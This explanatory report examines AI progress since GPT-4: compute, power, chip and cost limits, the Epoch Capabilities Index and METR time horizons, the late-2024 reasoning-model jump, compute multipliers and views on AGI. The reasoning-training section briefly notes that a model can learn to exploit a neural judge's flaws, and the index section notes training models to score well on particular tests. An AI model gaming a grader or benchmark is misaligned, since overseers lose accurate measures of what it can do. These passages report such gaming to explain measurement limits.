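If the largest runs of 2026 used about 10^27 operations, developers have already scaled up about 50 times from GPT-4, and reaching 10,000 times would require a further 200-fold increase. That is only slightly more than one step between the old GPT generations, but it would take several years. At the long-run growth rate of about fivefold a year, even a hundredfold increase takes nearly three years, and developers would probably release many models along the way.

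**Power.** Epoch expected a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations to need about 6 gigawatts. It took the 27 megawatts that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model and multiplied by 5,000 to match the larger run. It then divided by 24 to allow for more efficient chips, simpler arithmetic and longer training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Outside forecasts gave OpenAI and Anthropic 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Power therefore looks less restrictive than it did in 2024, although these totals cover many sites and the companies need much of the capacity to serve users.

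**Chips.** By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and OpenAI was using about 1.7 million. Epoch's central estimate for a single training run in 2030 was 100 million. If OpenAI's computing power keeps growing about fourfold a year, it would pass 100 million H100 equivalents near the end of 2028. Supply was still rising quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters. But access to chips is very uneven. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, China, has 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

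**Data.** At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would train a model with about 40 trillion parameters on about 800 trillion tokens. That is twice Epoch's low estimate of the token supply but far below its high one. Epoch thought that AI-generated text could add substantially to the supply. In 2025 it still listed shortages of good pretraining data and of practice tasks for reinforcement learning as possible obstacles.

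**Money** now looks like the tightest limit. In 2026, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output, and it used up most of the operating profits of the large technology companies behind it. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the rest of the industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% between them and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if total spending more than doubled every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

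A slowdown would delay larger models more than prevent them, since chips keep improving and new chips add to those already installed. If the largest training run used 10^27 operations in 2026 and runs grew fourfold a year, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2.6 × 10^29 operations, slightly more than Epoch's forecast. If growth instead fell to twofold a year after 2028, the largest run in 2030 would use about 6 × 10^28 operations, or 3,000 times GPT-4's compute.

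## Has progress since GPT-4 come in jumps or along a trend?

AI models' general ability has mostly risen along a trend since GPT-4, with one clear break. When the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, the best scores jumped by about nine months' worth of earlier progress, then rose about twice as fast as before. The strongest 2026 models with published Epoch AI scores are close to this faster trend.

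Most of the evidence comes from two scales, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and a measure called the time horizon.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, because early models score almost nothing on it and later ones get almost everything right. Epoch AI therefore links many benchmarks together. For each one, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's general ability to its expected score:

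score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the model's ability, which becomes its ECI score.
- b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%.
- a is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise around that point.

A computer estimates all of these numbers together from the results, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. Models that took both an old benchmark and a new one show how the two compare. Here is how two invented benchmarks would look, both with a slope of 0.2:

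| Ability | Score on an easier benchmark (b = 140) | Score on a harder benchmark (b = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but someone who followed only the harder benchmark would see almost no change for 20 points and then a jump from 12% to 50%.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, and scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new data. The index also has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can train models to do well on certain tests, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

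### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a scale with more intuitive units in March 2025. It rates tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of their successful times.
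2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 could work alone, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. Its even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

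The people METR timed were also new to each task. Someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster, so an AI with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do two hours of an experienced employee's work.

### Measuring a jump in months

A gain of 5 points means little unless one knows how long such a gain normally takes. The size of a jump is therefore easier to judge as the number of months of earlier progress that arrived at once. On the ECI, this is the model's distance above the trend divided by the usual monthly gain. For time horizons, which grow by doubling, the formula is

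months ahead = doubling time × log2(actual horizon / expected horizon)

Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. If the trend predicts a horizon of 10 hours and a new model reaches 80 hours, its horizon is eight times what was expected, or three doublings. The model is therefore 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months ahead of the trend.

Whether a new model looks like a jump depends heavily on the trend one chooses. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses Claude Opus 4.6, which looked like a leap. It had a time horizon of about 12 hours, while Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had one of about 5. The increase amounts to 1.26 doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, Opus 4.6 brought almost nine months of progress and was about six months ahead of the trend. If they double every 3.6 months,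 it was only two months ahead.

The measurement was also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from almost no improvement to nearly four doublings. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours literally.

### The break in late 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test whether progress had sped up: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine learning coding test.

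Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was one straight line. Another used two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a particular date.

A flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly, so the researchers compared the curves by cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, measured its error on later models, then added another data point and repeated the test. They judged the curves mainly by their error over the six months after the cutoff date.

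The study found strong evidence of acceleration on every measure except WeirdML. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to other models worked best overall. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, and their scores then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. However, several curves that keep getting steeper worked nearly as well, so the study could not establish whether progress would continue to accelerate.

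A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of work. The data also covers only about a year before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The date of the break is less certain than its existence. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October.

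Epoch AI has since published ECI data up to 1 September 2026, which make it possible to estimate the size of the jump. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models was at 132.6. Non-reasoning models were gaining about 6 points a year, so the 4.7-point gap equalled about nine months of progress at that rate.

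The rise was even sharper across individual releases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record in June 2024 with 130.0, then o1-mini scored 136.6 in September and o1 scored 142.7 in December. The record rose by almost 13 points in six months, which would have taken about two years at the earlier pace. These scores can easily be wrong by 2 or 3 points, but that is too little to explain the rise.

GPT-4 may also have been a jump. It led the index from 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the length of that lead as a record. In Epoch's September data, the longest lead by any later model was o1's, at three and a half months. GPT-4 scored about 3 points above the line Epoch later fitted to the leading non-reasoning models, which put it roughly six months ahead. Claude 3 Opus was about five months behind the same line when it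 took the lead by 0.3 points.

Bostrom therefore spoke to UnHerd during a plateau after a large advance. No other model surpassed GPT-4 until the trend line had reached GPT-4's level, though someone looking back in November 2023 could reasonably have expected the next major model to bring another leap.

### Are the strongest recent models above the trend?

In an August 2025 review of that year's models, Ryan Greenblatt concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. Epoch's data support this. GPT-5, released that month, scored within 0.1 points of the trend for reasoning models.

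The leading models of 2026 have also stayed close to it. This table divides each model's distance from the trend by 1.18 points, the usual gain in a month:

| Model | Release | ECI score | Trend on that date | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 158.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
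| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 163.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 163.7 | −1.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 0.6 |

The first three models set records and helped determine the line, so we should expect them to lie near it. Astra is a better test because Epoch fitted the line before Astra came out. Lee reports Astra's score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In that edition of the index, GPT-5.6 Sol's score had risen from 161 to 162, so Astra's small lead over the trend may come from a shift in the scale.

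Astra also shows that a model can set a record without a broad leap. Lee reports that it scored 170 on the mathematics benchmarks alone, the highest result so far, but 164 on software engineering, 3 points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now top the index. They may still be no higher than the trend predicts, because even a slight improvement on the previous best score sets a record. If the trend continued after June, it reached about 168 in mid-November, and a new record-holder had a 90% chance of scoring between 164 and 174. A model six months ahead of the trend would score about 175.

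Claude Mythos Preview was probably further ahead of the trend than any model in the table. Epoch gave Opus 4.6 a score of 155, so a gain like the 8 points on Anthropic's own version of the index would have put Mythos Preview at about 163 in April, three months ahead of the trend. The estimate is rough because the two indexes use different benchmarks. Opus 4.6 had been almost two months behind the trend, so part of the gain was catching up, and a jump for one company can be much smaller when measured against the whole industry.

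### Time horizons in 2026

By May 2026, the best models were close to exceeding what METR's tasks could measure, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The problem was a shortage of long tasks with reliable human completion times. In January, METR (2026) had reported that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

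METR published results from a harder set of tasks on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That growth over 20 months is equivalent to a doubling every 4.2 months, slightly slower than the fitted trend, though the two measurements used different tasks.

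*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models were weaker on tasks that require judgement.

In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40. By March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this forecast looked much too conservative. But the November figure of 27 hours was close to the original forecast. The apparent jump of several months with Opus 4.6 may therefore have been partly measurement error, or progress may have slowed afterward.

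The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Such an error would matter a great deal for judging whether an AI can do a week's work, but less for detecting jumps, because it would shift the new model's horizon and the trend together.

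The measured trend could be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are compared with the easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this.

The pace could change again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically.

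### How often do other technologies jump?

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has measured jumps in other technologies in much the same way. In a survey published in 2020, its researchers looked at 38 historical trends and found ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

Some of these events came from a new principle, as with the first nuclear weapons, which released vastly more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive. Others came from building something much bigger, as with the steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, which was far larger than any earlier ship. Bostrom had something like this second route in mind, although AI developers have so far increased training compute in smaller steps.

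About a third of the trends contained at least one of these very large jumps. This is probably too high a base rate for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends hoping to find jumps. Most of the trends also covered long periods, so the chance of a jump in any given few years would be much lower.

The threshold of a century also works poorly for AI. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a century of growth would multiply them by 10^100, which is meaningless. The survey shows that very large jumps happen but are unusual. It can't provide a precise probability of one in AI.

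On the ECI, GPT-4 scored about 126 and GPT-6 Astra about 166, and the evidence does not show that even Astra matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. To reach AGI in one step, a successor to GPT-4 would therefore probably have had to gain more than 40 points, which would have taken more than six years at the pace of 2023 and 2024. The fastest advance so far, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, was less than a third as large and took two releases.

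### Do these scales measure progress evenly?

Neither scale has a natural unit. Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the index, but nobody can check this the way one can check that two metre sticks are the same length. A benchmark shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better, except in the benchmark's own points.

The choice of unit can make the same progress look steady or accelerating. When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months. The time horizon in hours therefore grows faster and faster even though the ECI rises in a straight line.

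The time a task takes humans is not an even measure of its difficulty for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

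This could affect the evidence for acceleration. If the best models' time horizons doubled every seven months to reach about an hour in March 2025, they passed through the easy range between about mid-2022 and mid-2024. They would have grown quickly in that period with relatively little real improvement in the models. The speed-up that followed would then be larger than it appears from the raw time horizons.

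Measuring jumps in months avoids some of these difficulties. If the upper half of the ECI scale were stretched so that each point counted double, a model's score and the trend would both move, but the trend would still reach the model's score on the same date. This works well for scores that later models have matched. For a new record, measuring the jump requires extending the trend beyond the data, and the result again depends on the shape of the scale.

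Claims of acceleration are more open to doubt, because a line can get steeper when points become easier to gain, even if capability isn't improving any faster. The ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index agree, which is some reassurance, but all three are weighted towards the same kinds of work.

### Do the tests favour work that computers can check?

Epoch AI acknowledges that the measures showing clear acceleration are mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

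METR's tasks have the same bias. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to define. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests scored it. It did find similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons.

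*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

These ratios probably exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from ECI scores rather than measuring them directly. A constant gap would also not affect whether progress is smooth. If real tasks were always 33 times harder, a jump on the benchmarks would still appear as a jump at work. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If this slower growth continues beyond those four months, the steep trend since 2024 will look like a poor guide to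 most work.

### Can a steady index hide a sudden change in usefulness?

A small gain in general ability can make a large practical difference when a model is close to the standard a job requires. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as a paid professional's work.

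| Model | ECI score | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only 12 days apart. Fable 5 scored about 5 points higher on the ECI, equivalent to four months of progress, and completed almost twice as many projects. Opus 4.8 also did better than GPT-5.5 despite a slightly lower ECI score, so the index is only a rough guide to this kind of work.

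The best agent had completed only 2.5% of the projects when the Center for AI Safety launched the test. The newer results partly reflect better software around the models, and Fable 5 still failed on about 84% of projects. But if the share of projects completed continued to double every few months, AI could go from failing most of them to completing most of them within about a year, even if the ECI kept rising at its usual rate.

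The change could be sharper for some uses. An employer who must check everything a model produces may save little time until the model is reliable enough to work unchecked, and then may save a great deal. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

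## Did progress since GPT-4 come from scale or from new ideas?

Progress since GPT-4 has come from both scale and new ideas, but better methods and data have probably contributed more than larger training runs. The most important new method was reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It worked partly because developers applied it to models that were already large, so both sides can cite it as evidence.

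### What counts as a breakthrough?

People who agree about what developers changed can still disagree about whether any of it was a breakthrough, because new ideas differ greatly in size:

- **Tuning** adjusts an existing method, for example with a better learning rate or cleaner data.
- **A correction** fixes something the whole field was doing wrong. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data.
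- **A new training method** keeps the network but changes how it learns, as reasoning training does.
- **A new architecture** changes the network itself. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, largely replaced LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time.
- **A new theory of intelligence** would explain what current systems lack and how to build something that has it. Nothing since GPT-4 is a clear example.

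Someone who thinks scaling is enough can treat even a new training method as the normal engineering that goes with larger models. OpenAI (2025) took roughly this view of its reasoning model o3, describing the work as "retracing the scaling path" with reinforcement learning. ARC Prize sets a higher bar for what counts as a new idea. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called an early o3 result a "step-function increase," but the page was headed "New ideas still needed." Brooks sets the bar higher still, since his claim that the field was no closer to AGI in 2023 than 30 years earlier would mean that even the transformer did not count.

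### Compute multipliers

Researchers often measure an idea by how much computation it saves. If an old method needs 10^25 operations to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 10^24, the new method has a compute multiplier of 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10.

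There are three main ways to estimate multipliers:

- **Pick a score and track the compute needed to reach it.** The choice of score matters a lot. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that an easy threshold and a hard one could give rates of progress that differ by a factor of about ten.
- **Fit a formula to many models.** This uses more of the data, but the answer depends on whether the formula is right.
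- **Train models with and without the new method.** This is the cleanest comparison, but researchers can usually afford it only for small models.

The first approach can give badly wrong estimates when there are few models to compare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 244 million every year.

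### A sixfold saving each year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took the second approach. They used the method behind the ECI to put 179 models on one scale of ability, and then related ability to training compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

- C is the model's ability, and F is its training compute.
- k is how much ability rises with compute.
- b is the quality of the methods and data.

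They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, the models differ in size but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for the leading models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

The uncertainty is very large. Taken separately, the three Llama generations imply 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold savings a year, and the full range runs from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The formula also assumes that better methods help small and large models equally. Epoch AI's own article gives a best guess of about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50.

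The same formula gives a rough answer for the period since GPT-4. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Closing that gap through scale alone would have taken about 500 times GPT-4's compute, or between 190 and 6,300 times, depending on which Llama generation k is taken from. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. A tenfold increase would add 0.39 points, which is slightly more than a third of the gain, and it would explain less than half even with the Llama generation most favourable to scale.

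Some of the rest came from better data and from the extra computation GPT-5 uses when it runs for longer before answering, rather than from new ideas.

### Ideas that pay off at scale

It may be impossible to divide the credit neatly between scale and new ideas, because some ideas help more in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small transformers with LSTMs. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

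They extended these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations:

| Change | Compute multiplier at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Correcting the balance of parameters and data | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6 |
| **Total** | **About 3,360** |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all known improvements combined give small models a gain of less than 100 times.

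Scaling can therefore look like progress from new ideas. If a developer trains a larger transformer every year without changing the method, the models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

The figure of 352 is much less certain than the small-scale results. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to more than 100,000 times as much compute. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

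*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) covers a later period. Patel and Han trained small models with each year's public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0, and better model recipes gave 3.7. The newer collections drew on far more of the web and filtered it more carefully, which was useful but hardly a theoretical breakthrough.

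Patel and Han caution against dismissing the work on models, though. They think its main benefit was making very large training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable. Their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, too few to show this benefit. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from more of the data.

### How reasoning training works

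OpenAI kept many details of its first reasoning models secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method openly in Guo and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its simplest version, R1-Zero, works as follows:

1. Developers start with a pretrained model. DeepSeek used its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters.
2. The model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer. Each attempt contains a chain of reasoning and a final answer.
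3. A program marks each attempt by simple rules. It compares the answer with the correct one or runs the code, and checks that the reasoning and answer are in the required format.
4. The training program compares each mark with the average for that problem. It then adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The process repeats over a large number of problems.

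Nobody has to show the model how to reason. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek also avoided using a second neural network as the judge, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's flaws instead of solving the problem.

This training raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high school students, from 15.6% to 71.0%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the score reached 86.7% when the model answered each question many times and its most common answer was used. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

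DeepSeek fixed this in the full R1 model by first training it on thousands of long worked examples. After a round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek selected the model's best answers, mixed them with other material to make about 800,000 examples, and trained on those. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a final round that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

The fourth step is why reasoning training needs a capable model to begin with. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets 4 right, with 1 mark for each correct answer. The average is 0.25, so correct attempts are 0.75 above it and wrong ones are 0.25 below. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the rest and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it 0.01% of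 the time, the chance is 0.16%.

### What o1 and o3 gained

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 12% | 74% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 60.3% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 808 | 1,673 |

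The gains were uneven. On GPQA Diamond, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology. On some language tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

For o3, OpenAI increased the training compute and the amount of reasoning by another factor of ten. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. In December 2024, an early version scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained this version on the benchmark's public practice puzzles, and it released a different version of o3 the following April.

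### Is reasoning training scaling or a new idea?

The best evidence that reasoning training was a new idea is how little extra training compute it needed. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pretraining compute. By that curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, whereas reasoning training probably added less than 20% to total training compute. Estimates for other models and tests ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about ten.

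OpenAI may also have made these gains without a larger base model. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have started from the newer GPT-4.1 instead.

Reasoning training arguably counts as scaling because performance rises smoothly with compute, as it does in pretraining. OpenAI found that o1 improved this way both with more reinforcement learning compute and with more time spent on each answer. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI expected growth in reasoning training compute to slow to about fourfold a year, the same rate as training compute overall.

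Much of the benefit also comes from computation at the time of answering. Ord (2025), in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its probable starting point. He estimated how well the reasoning model would do if its answers were only as long as the older model's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning:

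| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning. Ord attributed larger shares to it because he accounted for the reasoning model's longer answers even with extended thinking turned off. Ord and Epoch AI both assume that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the starting point.

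Ord's results show that much of the improvement depends on extra computation each time a user asks a question. The new training also mattered, because it taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long.

Scale and new ideas therefore both contributed to progress since GPT-4. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that reinforcement learning began to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward at the start. Epoch AI similarly thinks that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Scale made reasoning training useful, but the jump in late 2024 still required the change in method.

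### Could fixing one mistake unlock AGI?

In Bostrom's missing-insight scenario, developers are doing one thing wrong, and fixing it unlocks much more. The largest known gains from a single idea give some sense of how big such a jump could be:

| Idea | Estimated compute multiplier | How quickly the gains came |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the balance of parameters and data | 3.7 at 2023 scale | Two years passed before researchers found the error |
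| Reasoning training | About 10 | Large gains within months |
| The transformer | About 77 at 2017 scale, 352 at 2023 scale | Gains grew over six years as developers scaled up |

The 2022 correction is the closest match to Bostrom's description, since nearly the whole field had been following the wrong advice, but it also brought the smallest gain. Byrnes suggests that the mistake lasted so long because it cost little until training runs became huge and finding it required many expensive runs. Researchers would probably notice a much more costly mistake sooner, unless it too mattered only at large scale.

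All of these gains are far smaller than the 40 or more ECI points that probably separated GPT-4 from AGI. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a single idea would need a multiplier of about 20,000 to add 40 points. With the other values of k, the required multiplier ranges from about 4,000 to more than a million.

A smaller insight might be enough now, because models have improved so much. By the same formula, a tenfold multiplier would add about 9 points, or eight months of progress at the recent rate. Another idea as valuable as the transformer was at 2023 scale would add about 23 points, or 20 months of progress. These figures are rough because the formula comes from older and much smaller models.

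The gains could also arrive faster than the transformer's did. In 2017, developers still had to build the computing power that would make the transformer so valuable. A comparable idea today could have most of its effect in the first large model that used it. Reasoning training spread quickly because developers could add it to models they already had, and DeepSeek released a rival to o1 about four months after o1-preview. An idea that required a new architecture would take longer, because developers would have to test it at several sizes and then pretrain a large model from scratch.

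The history of language models is only a limited guide to how a new approach would progress. Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved on the transformer by less than a factor of ten. He takes this as a sign that researchers quickly get close to the best a given approach can do, which makes it less likely that today's models contain a huge overlooked mistake. But Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually, and if researchers reached its limits just as quickly, it could improve very suddenly.

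Compute multipliers also can't measure an idea that gives models an ability they would otherwise lack at any scale. For example, a way for models to keep learning after training might add little to their benchmark scores at first but remove one of the main obstacles to AGI.

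## Does AGI need new theoretical breakthroughs?

Many AI researchers doubt that larger versions of today's systems will reach AGI, because they think these systems lack abilities that more compute can't provide. By late 2026, models had at least partly gained several of these abilities, but still learned poorly from experience and lagged behind people on work that calls for judgement. Nobody has shown that scaling can't close these gaps, though the progress so far may not have come from scaling alone.

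### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

The best-known evidence that this view is common is a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published in March 2025 alongside a panel report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 76% said it was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

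"Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, so these respondents doubted every approach then in use. But "scaling up" suggests adding compute without changing the methods. A researcher could have answered "very unlikely" whether they thought AGI needed one more training method or a new theory of intelligence. The survey shows that most respondents expected new ideas to be necessary, but not how large those ideas would have to be.

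*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* also reports that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% were from companies. That is about 90 company researchers, and roughly 114 respondents did not choose either of the two sceptical answers, so it is possible, though unlikely, that every company researcher disagreed with the majority.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the panel thought that AI systems planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events. It also found gaps in the systems' causal reasoning and understanding of physical reality. The article reports that 60% of respondents expected that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic, which means they use explicit rules and symbols.

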